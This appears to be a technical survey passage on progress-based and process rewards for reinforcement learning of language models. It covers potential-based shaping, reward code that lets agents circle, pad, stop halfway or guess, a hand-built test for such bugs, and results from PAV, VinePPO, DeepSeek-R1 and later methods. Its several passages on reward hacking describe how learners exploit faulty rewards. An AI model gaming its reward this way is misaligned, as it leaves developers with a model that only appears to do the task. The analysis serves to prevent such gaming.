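If a bicycle rider is rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not penalized for moving away, the rider can keep collecting reward by going in circles and never arrive. At 1 point per metre, a circle ten metres across earns 10 points per lap. If moving away loses as much as moving closer gains, a lap earns 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that aren't differences in potential. Progress rewards avoid this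 problem unless a developer clips the negative ones to zero, perhaps to encourage exploration.

The failure still occurs when language models write the reward code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a model to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one of these, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction added a full point. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time, compared with 100% under a hand-written reward. These agents were small networks trained from scratch, so the result shows that the incentive exists but not how quickly a language model would find it.

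A bonus that the learner can collect only once stops it from circling back for more, but Wang and colleagues point out that such a bonus can still change which policy is best. The rewards for intermediate results that Fu and colleagues tried to fix have the same problem.

### Partial credit in the outcome reward

In some tasks, the outcome reward gives credit for partial work, and shaping can't correct that. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for a sound partial solution that stops halfway. If trying for the full answer earns 0.3 on average, stopping is the best policy. Adding progress under return-to-go credit multiplies both values by 1 + α and subtracts the same amount from both, so stopping is still the best policy, as the policy invariance theorem implies.

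This may be what the developer wants. A partial credit of 0.5 makes a sound half-solution worth as much as a 50% chance of a full one, and a user who might act on a wrong answer could reasonably agree. But it is a mistake to choose 0.5 just because it is a convenient way to help the model learn, without intending to value the two equally.

Stopping was best here because a failed attempt lost the partial credit. If the model keeps the 0.5 when it fails, trying earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, which is better than stopping. Lowering the partial credit below the model's success rate also works, but on a question the model solves 1% of the time, the credit would have to be less than 0.01. That gives hardly any signal on the questions that most need it.

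### When training doesn't find the best policy

Correct scoring removes the reward for stopping, but even if trying the hard part is then the best policy, training may produce too few successes for the model to learn it. Suppose a model has already learned to stop at the halfway point and tries the hard part only 2% of the time. If 30% of those attempts succeed, 0.6% of its solutions are correct, and about 91% of groups of 16 contain no correct solution. In those groups, abandoned solutions and failed attempts each total −0.2α, so training on these totals doesn't favor trying over stopping.

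Partial rewards can slow learning even when full success gets a larger reward. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studies agents that get extra reward when their behaviour matches a written instruction. In the simulated version, a full match gets 1 and a partial match gets 0.5. The paper derives that the push towards successful policies depends on how much more reward they get than partly matching ones. Giving partial matches 0.5 instead of nothing halves that difference.

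In three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards, instruction rewards helped a learner that explored poorly on its own, although its success rates stayed modest. But agents with instruction rewards learned more slowly than agents trained by an ordinary method that explores well. So a partial reward may look useful mainly because the comparison is with a weak learner.

Huang and colleagues also argue that instruction rewards can take a potential-based form, which would leave the best policy unchanged. This doesn't fit well with their analysis of speed. If the rewards cancelled completely, a partial match would add nothing to an agent's total, and the gap wouldn't shrink. The gap shrinks only if some potential remains at the end, which brings back the halfway-point problem.

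### A test to run before training

A developer can find most scoring mistakes before training by writing a few solutions by hand and running them through the actual reward code. These should include complete, abandoned, padded, truncated and guessed solutions to the same question. For the halfway example with α = 1, the totals should match the middle column.

| Constructed solution | Correct total | Total if unfinished work keeps its last value |
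|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Complete but wrong | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Complete, correct and padded | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Abandoned halfway | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Abandoned halfway and padded | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Truncated halfway | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correct guess without working | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The simplest rule is that an abandoned solution should get the same total as a wrong one, unless the developer deliberately chooses otherwise. Checking this is more reliable than checking whether stopping gets a higher reward than trying. In this example, the faulty code still rewards trying more than stopping at α = 0.5, so the second check would miss a mistake that becomes harmful on a harder problem or at a higher weight.

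Padding a solution shouldn't change its total reward. If it does, the code may be summing something other than progress, such as the scores for correct steps that led models to write endless filler. It may also be subtracting an average once per step. To detect that subtraction, the developer has to put all the solutions in one group and normalize them as in training.

On a yes-or-no question, guessing is right half the time and earns an average of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a derivation that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.4. Guessing is therefore the best policy under the outcome reward alone, and adding a potential-based reward cannot change that. The developer has to choose questions that are harder to guess or grade the working as well as the answer.

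Under own-step credit, a developer can't detect stalling from totals, because a padded solution and an unpadded one have the same total. To detect it, the developer has to stop at several points partway through solutions, sample possible next lines from the policy, and compare the average credit for attempts, restatements and endings. This takes rollouts from both the policy and the prover. The check should also use the trained verifier, since a verifier that scores restatements 0.02 too high adds 0.1 to the credit of each one at α = 5.

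Hand-written solutions cover only the shortcuts that the developer thought of, so a check during training is still useful. Wang and colleagues ran short trials of 500 episodes and flagged a reward function if the average reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. The flag was sometimes wrong, and removing it raised success on one task from 71% to 100% in a small rerun with three random seeds.

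Progress rewards allow a more exact check. If the code scores every ending by its true outcome, the average total reward in a batch must equal

$$(1+\alpha) \times \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{average starting value}$$

In the halfway example with α = 1, a policy that always tries should have an average total reward of 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the logged accuracy is 30% but the average total is 0.5, some solutions' totals still include a reward that should have cancelled. The developer can then sort the batch by how far each solution's total exceeds $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(x)$ and read the ones at the top.

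## What training runs and searches have shown

Correct scoring only keeps a progress reward from doing harm. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues ran the first large experiments on whether the reward helps. They reported that earlier automated PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only one or two percentage points in reinforcement learning.

### Training Gemma models on progress

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 9B on MATH with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, and compared the results with those from training on outcome rewards alone. They measured accuracy on 500 test problems.

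| Result with progress rewards | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Gain over the starting policy | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over outcome-only training | 7 points | 6–7 points |
| Sample efficiency relative to outcome-only training | 6 times | 5 times |

The main text reports a gain of more than 7 points over outcome-only training for both models, but the learning curves for the 9B model show a gain of 6. For each model, three runs with different random seeds ended within 0.3 points of each other, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of a single lucky run.

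The 2B model trained on progress also beat the outcome-only model when each had several attempts at a problem, with a Pass@N more than 7 points higher at every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar. With 16 or 32 attempts, the model trained on progress solved many problems that the fine-tuned model had missed in 256, and more of them than the outcome-only model did.

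As a control, Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with the base policy's value instead of progress. Test accuracy soon fell, although the training reward kept rising. So a dense reward based on rollouts isn't enough by itself to produce the gains.

The sample efficiency figures don't count the samples used to train the verifier. With batches of 32, the full 2B run used about 320,000 solutions. Reaching the same accuracy in a sixth of the updates saves about 270,000 of them, but training the verifier took at least six million completions, so for a single run the method used more samples in total. Many of those completions were short because they started partway through a solution, and a developer can reuse a verifier in later runs. The higher final accuracy may also justify the extra sampling.

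The runs also don't show why progress helped. Setlur and colleagues report no variant with return-to-go credit, so the gains are evidence only for own-step credit, which the shaping theorem doesn't cover. They also didn't reward progress measured under the current policy itself in these runs, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on a separate prover. All of the runs used one family of models and one benchmark. Prakash and Buvanesh tested progress rewards independently, but on a graph puzzle that the policy never solved, so their experiment neither confirms nor refutes the MATH results.

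The limit of 512 tokens per answer may matter most. Much of the success of later outcome-only training came from models learning to reason for thousands of tokens, which the limit made impossible in these runs.

### Searching with progress scores

Setlur and colleagues compared beam search over N partial solutions, ranked by progress scores, with the usual method of sampling N complete solutions and using an ORM to choose one. Beam search was about 10 points more accurate for the 2B and 9B models and 8 points for the 27B model. Both methods used the same N but not the same compute, because the beam search samples three candidates for every step it keeps.

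Part of the gain comes from better judgement of finished solutions. For the 9B model at N = 128, the PAV beat the ORM by 4 points when used only to choose among complete solutions. The rest presumably comes from dropping bad partial solutions early and spending the computation on better ones. Setlur and colleagues also estimated that using progress in beam search was 8 times as compute-efficient as ranking by value alone.

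Their figures for compute efficiency over the ORM are inconsistent, though all of them are based on the compute needed to match the ORM's accuracy with 128 samples.

| Base policy | Gain marked on the plots | Gain in the discussion of the same plots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 9B | 2 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 27B | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The abstract uses the first set (1.5–5 times), while a section heading uses the second (5–10 times). The difference is probably an error, and the smaller figures are safer to quote. Counting the three candidates per step in only the first set would not explain it, because Setlur and colleagues write that the larger figures already include the extra candidates, and no single factor turns 10 into 5 for one model and into 2 for another.

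### Better estimates of the policy's own progress

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate credit helps even without a separate prover. They replaced PPO's value network with nine rollouts of the current policy after every step, and credited each step with the change in the success rate. They kept everything else the same, including the settings they had tuned for ordinary PPO.

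The VinePPO paper compares training methods on two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, using MATH and GSM8K, with 64 solutions per training question for every method. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both datasets, and the gap was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. VinePPO's extra rollouts made each update slower, but the model needed fewer updates.

| Model | Time per update | Updates to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
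|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | up to 5 times longer | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | up to 2 times longer | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

Exact estimates of the policy's own progress would add nothing, but rollouts help because a single outcome is a very noisy estimate of what a step contributed. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. The next table shows how many times training must sample that step before its average credit is twice the standard error.

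| Credit for the step | Average credit | Standard deviation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus the exact value before the step | 0.1 | 0.46 | 84 |
| Difference between two nine-rollout estimates | 0.1 | 0.20 | 17 |
| First row plus 5 times the exact progress | 0.6 | 0.46 | 3 |

The last row imitates the 2B run of Setlur and colleagues, with α = 5, but uses the policy as its own prover and assumes a perfect verifier. Even without a complementary prover, the step stands out from the noise far sooner, because the progress term adds signal without adding noise. A higher learning rate wouldn't have this effect, since it magnifies both signal and noise. So a good verifier could have produced much of the gain in the Gemma runs without a complementary prover. A real verifier makes errors, which make the advantage smaller than in this ideal case.

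Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that PPO's value network was worse than standard checks suggested. It explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, which normally indicates a well-trained network. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the network picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. This could be because it mostly learns which questions are easy, which helps it predict outcomes but not choose between steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the text differs most from what it was trained on.

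This may also be a problem for a PAV, which is another network that predicts values. A PAV's task is easier because its prover doesn't change during training and it learns from 20 rollouts per prefix instead of one outcome. Developers should still test whether it correctly ranks different steps from the same state, as well as whether its predictions are accurate on average.

*VinePPO* counted an estimate of a state's success rate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the rate over 256 rollouts, and 70–90% of the nine-rollout estimates passed. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of 1/9, so if the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and neither passes. Such a high pass rate means that in most states the policy almost always succeeded or almost always failed. This fits the paper's other finding that most steps make little or no progress. A few steps decide the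 outcome, and better credit assignment can help at those steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cautions that feeding a partial solution back into a model isn't always equivalent to letting the model continue from where it was. Estimates from such restarts are therefore unbiased only for the restarted process. The survey recommends measuring how much the results vary between identical restarts.

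### Longer reasoning and agents

Rollouts take much more compute as the number of steps grows. If a solution has $L$ steps and a developer samples $K$ rollouts after each, the rollouts contain about $KL/2$ times as many tokens as the solution, because on average half of the solution remains to be written. With nine rollouts per step, the ratio is 45 for a solution of ten steps and 900 for one of 200. Long reasoning therefore needs either larger steps or estimates that take less compute.

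Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divided long reasoning into blocks, such as separate attempts at a problem, and rewarded each block for raising the chance that the model would be right if it had to stop thinking and answer. The prover is the same model without further reasoning, as in the methods based on answer probabilities. They reported two to three times the accuracy gain over the starting models that outcome-only training gave, and about 1.5 times its token efficiency, though the accuracy gains were small in absolute terms. Setlur also worked on this method, so it extends the PAV results but isn't an independent check of them.

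In *StepWiser* (2025), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues changed the verifier instead. They trained a model to split its reasoning into coherent chunks and used rollouts to label each chunk. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before judging each chunk. Some of the labels measure progress by comparing the success rate after a chunk with the rate before it. The judge found errors better than verifiers that output only a score, and it improved search. In training, the judge was used only to select good solutions to imitate, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy has an incentive to fool it.

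Sampling rollouts from intermediate steps is harder for agents. Kazemnejad and colleagues could sample from any point in a solution because they only had to feed the unfinished text back into the model. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database can't return to its earlier state so easily, unless the developer has a simulator that can be reset. Oh and colleagues use a probability ratio that needs no rollouts, but their evidence comes from choosing among finished attempts. They propose the ratio for search and for monitoring deployed agents, and neither use would show whether it is safe as a training reward.

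For questions about long documents, *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a substitute for measuring progress that needs less compute. A judge model compares each step with a reference solution, and training adjusts the step's credit so that valid steps in a failed solution don't receive the full penalty. As in *ExpRL*, and despite the method's name, this measures agreement with one solution rather than progress.

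### Process rewards in 2026

Other recent methods keep an ordinary PRM and change how its scores enter the update. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) score each solution by averaging its step scores over windows of three steps, with a deduction for windows where the scores fluctuate. They then subtract the average score of the wrong answers in the group from each wrong answer's score, and leave the scores of correct answers unchanged. In one of their examples, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 and the wrong answers average 0.643, so the solution gets a bonus of 0.093 before weighting.

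In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in MATH and compared their method with DAPO, an outcome-only method derived from GRPO. With 8 answers per question, their method scored 74.9% on 500 MATH problems and 59.0% on the AMC 2023 contest, while DAPO scored 69.7% and 52.0% with 16 answers per question. With 4 answers per question, their method scored 23.6% on MinervaMath, compared with 18.8% for DAPO with 16. These scores are averages over ten runs, so they are more reliable than many results in this field.

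Using half as many answers didn't halve the compute, because the PRM has 7 billion parameters and needs nearly five times as much arithmetic to read a token as the small model needs to write one. If writing a token takes 1 unit of compute, training on it takes about 3 and scoring it about 4.7. Eight scored answers then take about 70 units per token of answer length, and 16 unscored ones take 64. Higher accuracy for roughly equal compute is still a good result, but the gains also drew on the knowledge of a larger model, which the outcome-only runs didn't have.

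Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that their subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. This would be true if they subtracted the same number from every answer, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. That changes the average update by removing a bonus that pushed the policy towards wrong but well-written answers. Removing this bonus is the method's main benefit, so their mistaken explanation doesn't count against the design.

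The method can still favor stopping early. Suppose every solution in a group is wrong. Half contain three safe steps that score 0.9 each, followed by three failed steps that score 0.3 each, for an average of 0.6. The other half stop after the safe steps and average 0.9. The group's average is 0.75, so the solutions that stopped get +0.15 and the ones that continued get −0.15. A correct solution in the group would count in favor of continuing, but on the hardest questions there may not be one. This example follows from the formula and doesn't show how often the problem occurred in the actual runs.

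Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, identify three problems with adding step scores to GRPO. Normalizing process, outcome and format rewards together mixes them up, so they normalize each separately. The scored steps may not match the decisions that matter, so they group neighbouring text with similar scores. Summing the scores of later steps makes solutions too long or too short, depending on the scores' sign, so they divide the summed credit by length. They report higher accuracy than GRPO on math, using a PRM, and on questions that require several facts, using a signal from a teacher model.

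The third problem made *DeepSeekMath*'s process rewards favor long wrong answers in the earlier example. But dividing by length is a poor fix if the step rewards measure progress. If a failed solution's progress totals −0.4, dividing by length gives −0.04 for 10 steps but only −0.01 for 40. The undivided total is the same for both, so division makes padding failed solutions advantageous again.

*SHAPE* (2026) stays closer to rewarding progress. It uses potential-based rewards with a discount that depends on length, and reports better accuracy with fewer tokens. If the learner doesn't discount its rewards, a line of filler reduces the total reward by $(1-\gamma)\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. At γ = 0.98, that is 0.014 when the potential is 0.7 but only 0.002 when it is 0.1. This gives a model room to explore while it is far from a solution and discourages extra lines once it is close.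 But it also penalizes length, so the policy that earns the most reward may no longer be the most accurate. A developer who wants shorter answers might accept that, but policy invariance no longer holds.

### The case for outcome rewards alone

The best argument against all of these methods is that models have improved so much without them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a large base model with GRPO, using rules that rewarded only the final answer and the format, not individual steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

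DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since labels from models were unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI accepted that a PRM can help rank answers or guide a search, but found the benefit small compared with the extra compute it needs in large-scale training.

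Rewarding progress resolves only the second of DeepSeek-AI's objections, since rollouts measure the chance of success without anyone judging the step. Splitting solutions into steps at line breaks worked for short Gemma solutions, but it is arbitrary for reasoning that wanders over thousands of tokens. A PAV is also a learned model that a policy can exploit, even if rewarding progress removes the incentive to pad solutions.

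Outcome rewards have been hard to beat by much in later comparisons. The best fix that Gao and colleagues found for summed PRM scores added less than a point. Developers can also assign credit more finely without scoring steps. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* measures how much the outcome depends on individual tokens by changing them, then shifts credit towards the tokens that matter most. A version that needs less compute estimates the same influence from gradients. Both versions did clearly better than GRPO, and they give some of the benefit of step rewards without a PRM or a prover.

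OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders don't have access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This practice rules out any process reward model or process advantage verifier that reads the reasoning steps, but it still allows progress to be estimated from rollouts if only their final answers are graded.

But outcome-only training needs some successes to learn from. A model that already solves 15.6% of a contest will answer many questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* is strong evidence that a capable model doesn't need step rewards on such questions, but weak evidence about questions the model almost never solves. On those, a good prover could reward progress even when every attempt fails.

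### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison gives the outcome-only run as much total compute as the run that rewards progress, counting the prover's rollouts, verifier training and scoring. The outcome-only run can use the extra compute to sample more answers. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, sampling 160 answers instead of 16 cuts the chance that all of them are wrong from 85% to 20%. Some of the apparent benefit of rewarding progress may therefore come from sampling more. Counting rollouts isn't enough either, because software can generate text in large batches much more efficiently than it can update a model. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured time on the same hardware, which is a better standard but also depends on how efficiently each method's code runs.

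Answer length can distort a comparison between methods. A method may gain accuracy only by writing more, and a tight length limit may hold back one method more than another. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* found that training with a short limit made reasoning much shorter under plain GRPO, even with no reward for brevity, but accuracy fell and training became less stable. Two runs with different limits may therefore get different results for reasons other than their rewards. Comparisons should use the same limit in training and report accuracy at several limits in testing, including one long enough that few answers hit it.

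Progress rewards are supposed to help on problems that the policy can't yet solve, but a gain in average accuracy may come entirely from problems it already solved half the time. So a comparison should report accuracy separately on problems that the starting policy failed.

Some of those problems may have gone unsolved only by chance. If the starting policy solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it fails all of 256 attempts with probability $0.995^{256}$, or about 28%. The same policy would solve that problem at least once in 72% of new sets of 256 attempts, and in 15% of sets of only 32. A fair test therefore gives the starting policy a second set of attempts at the problems it failed, and counts only what the trained policy solves beyond what the starting policy solves on that second set.
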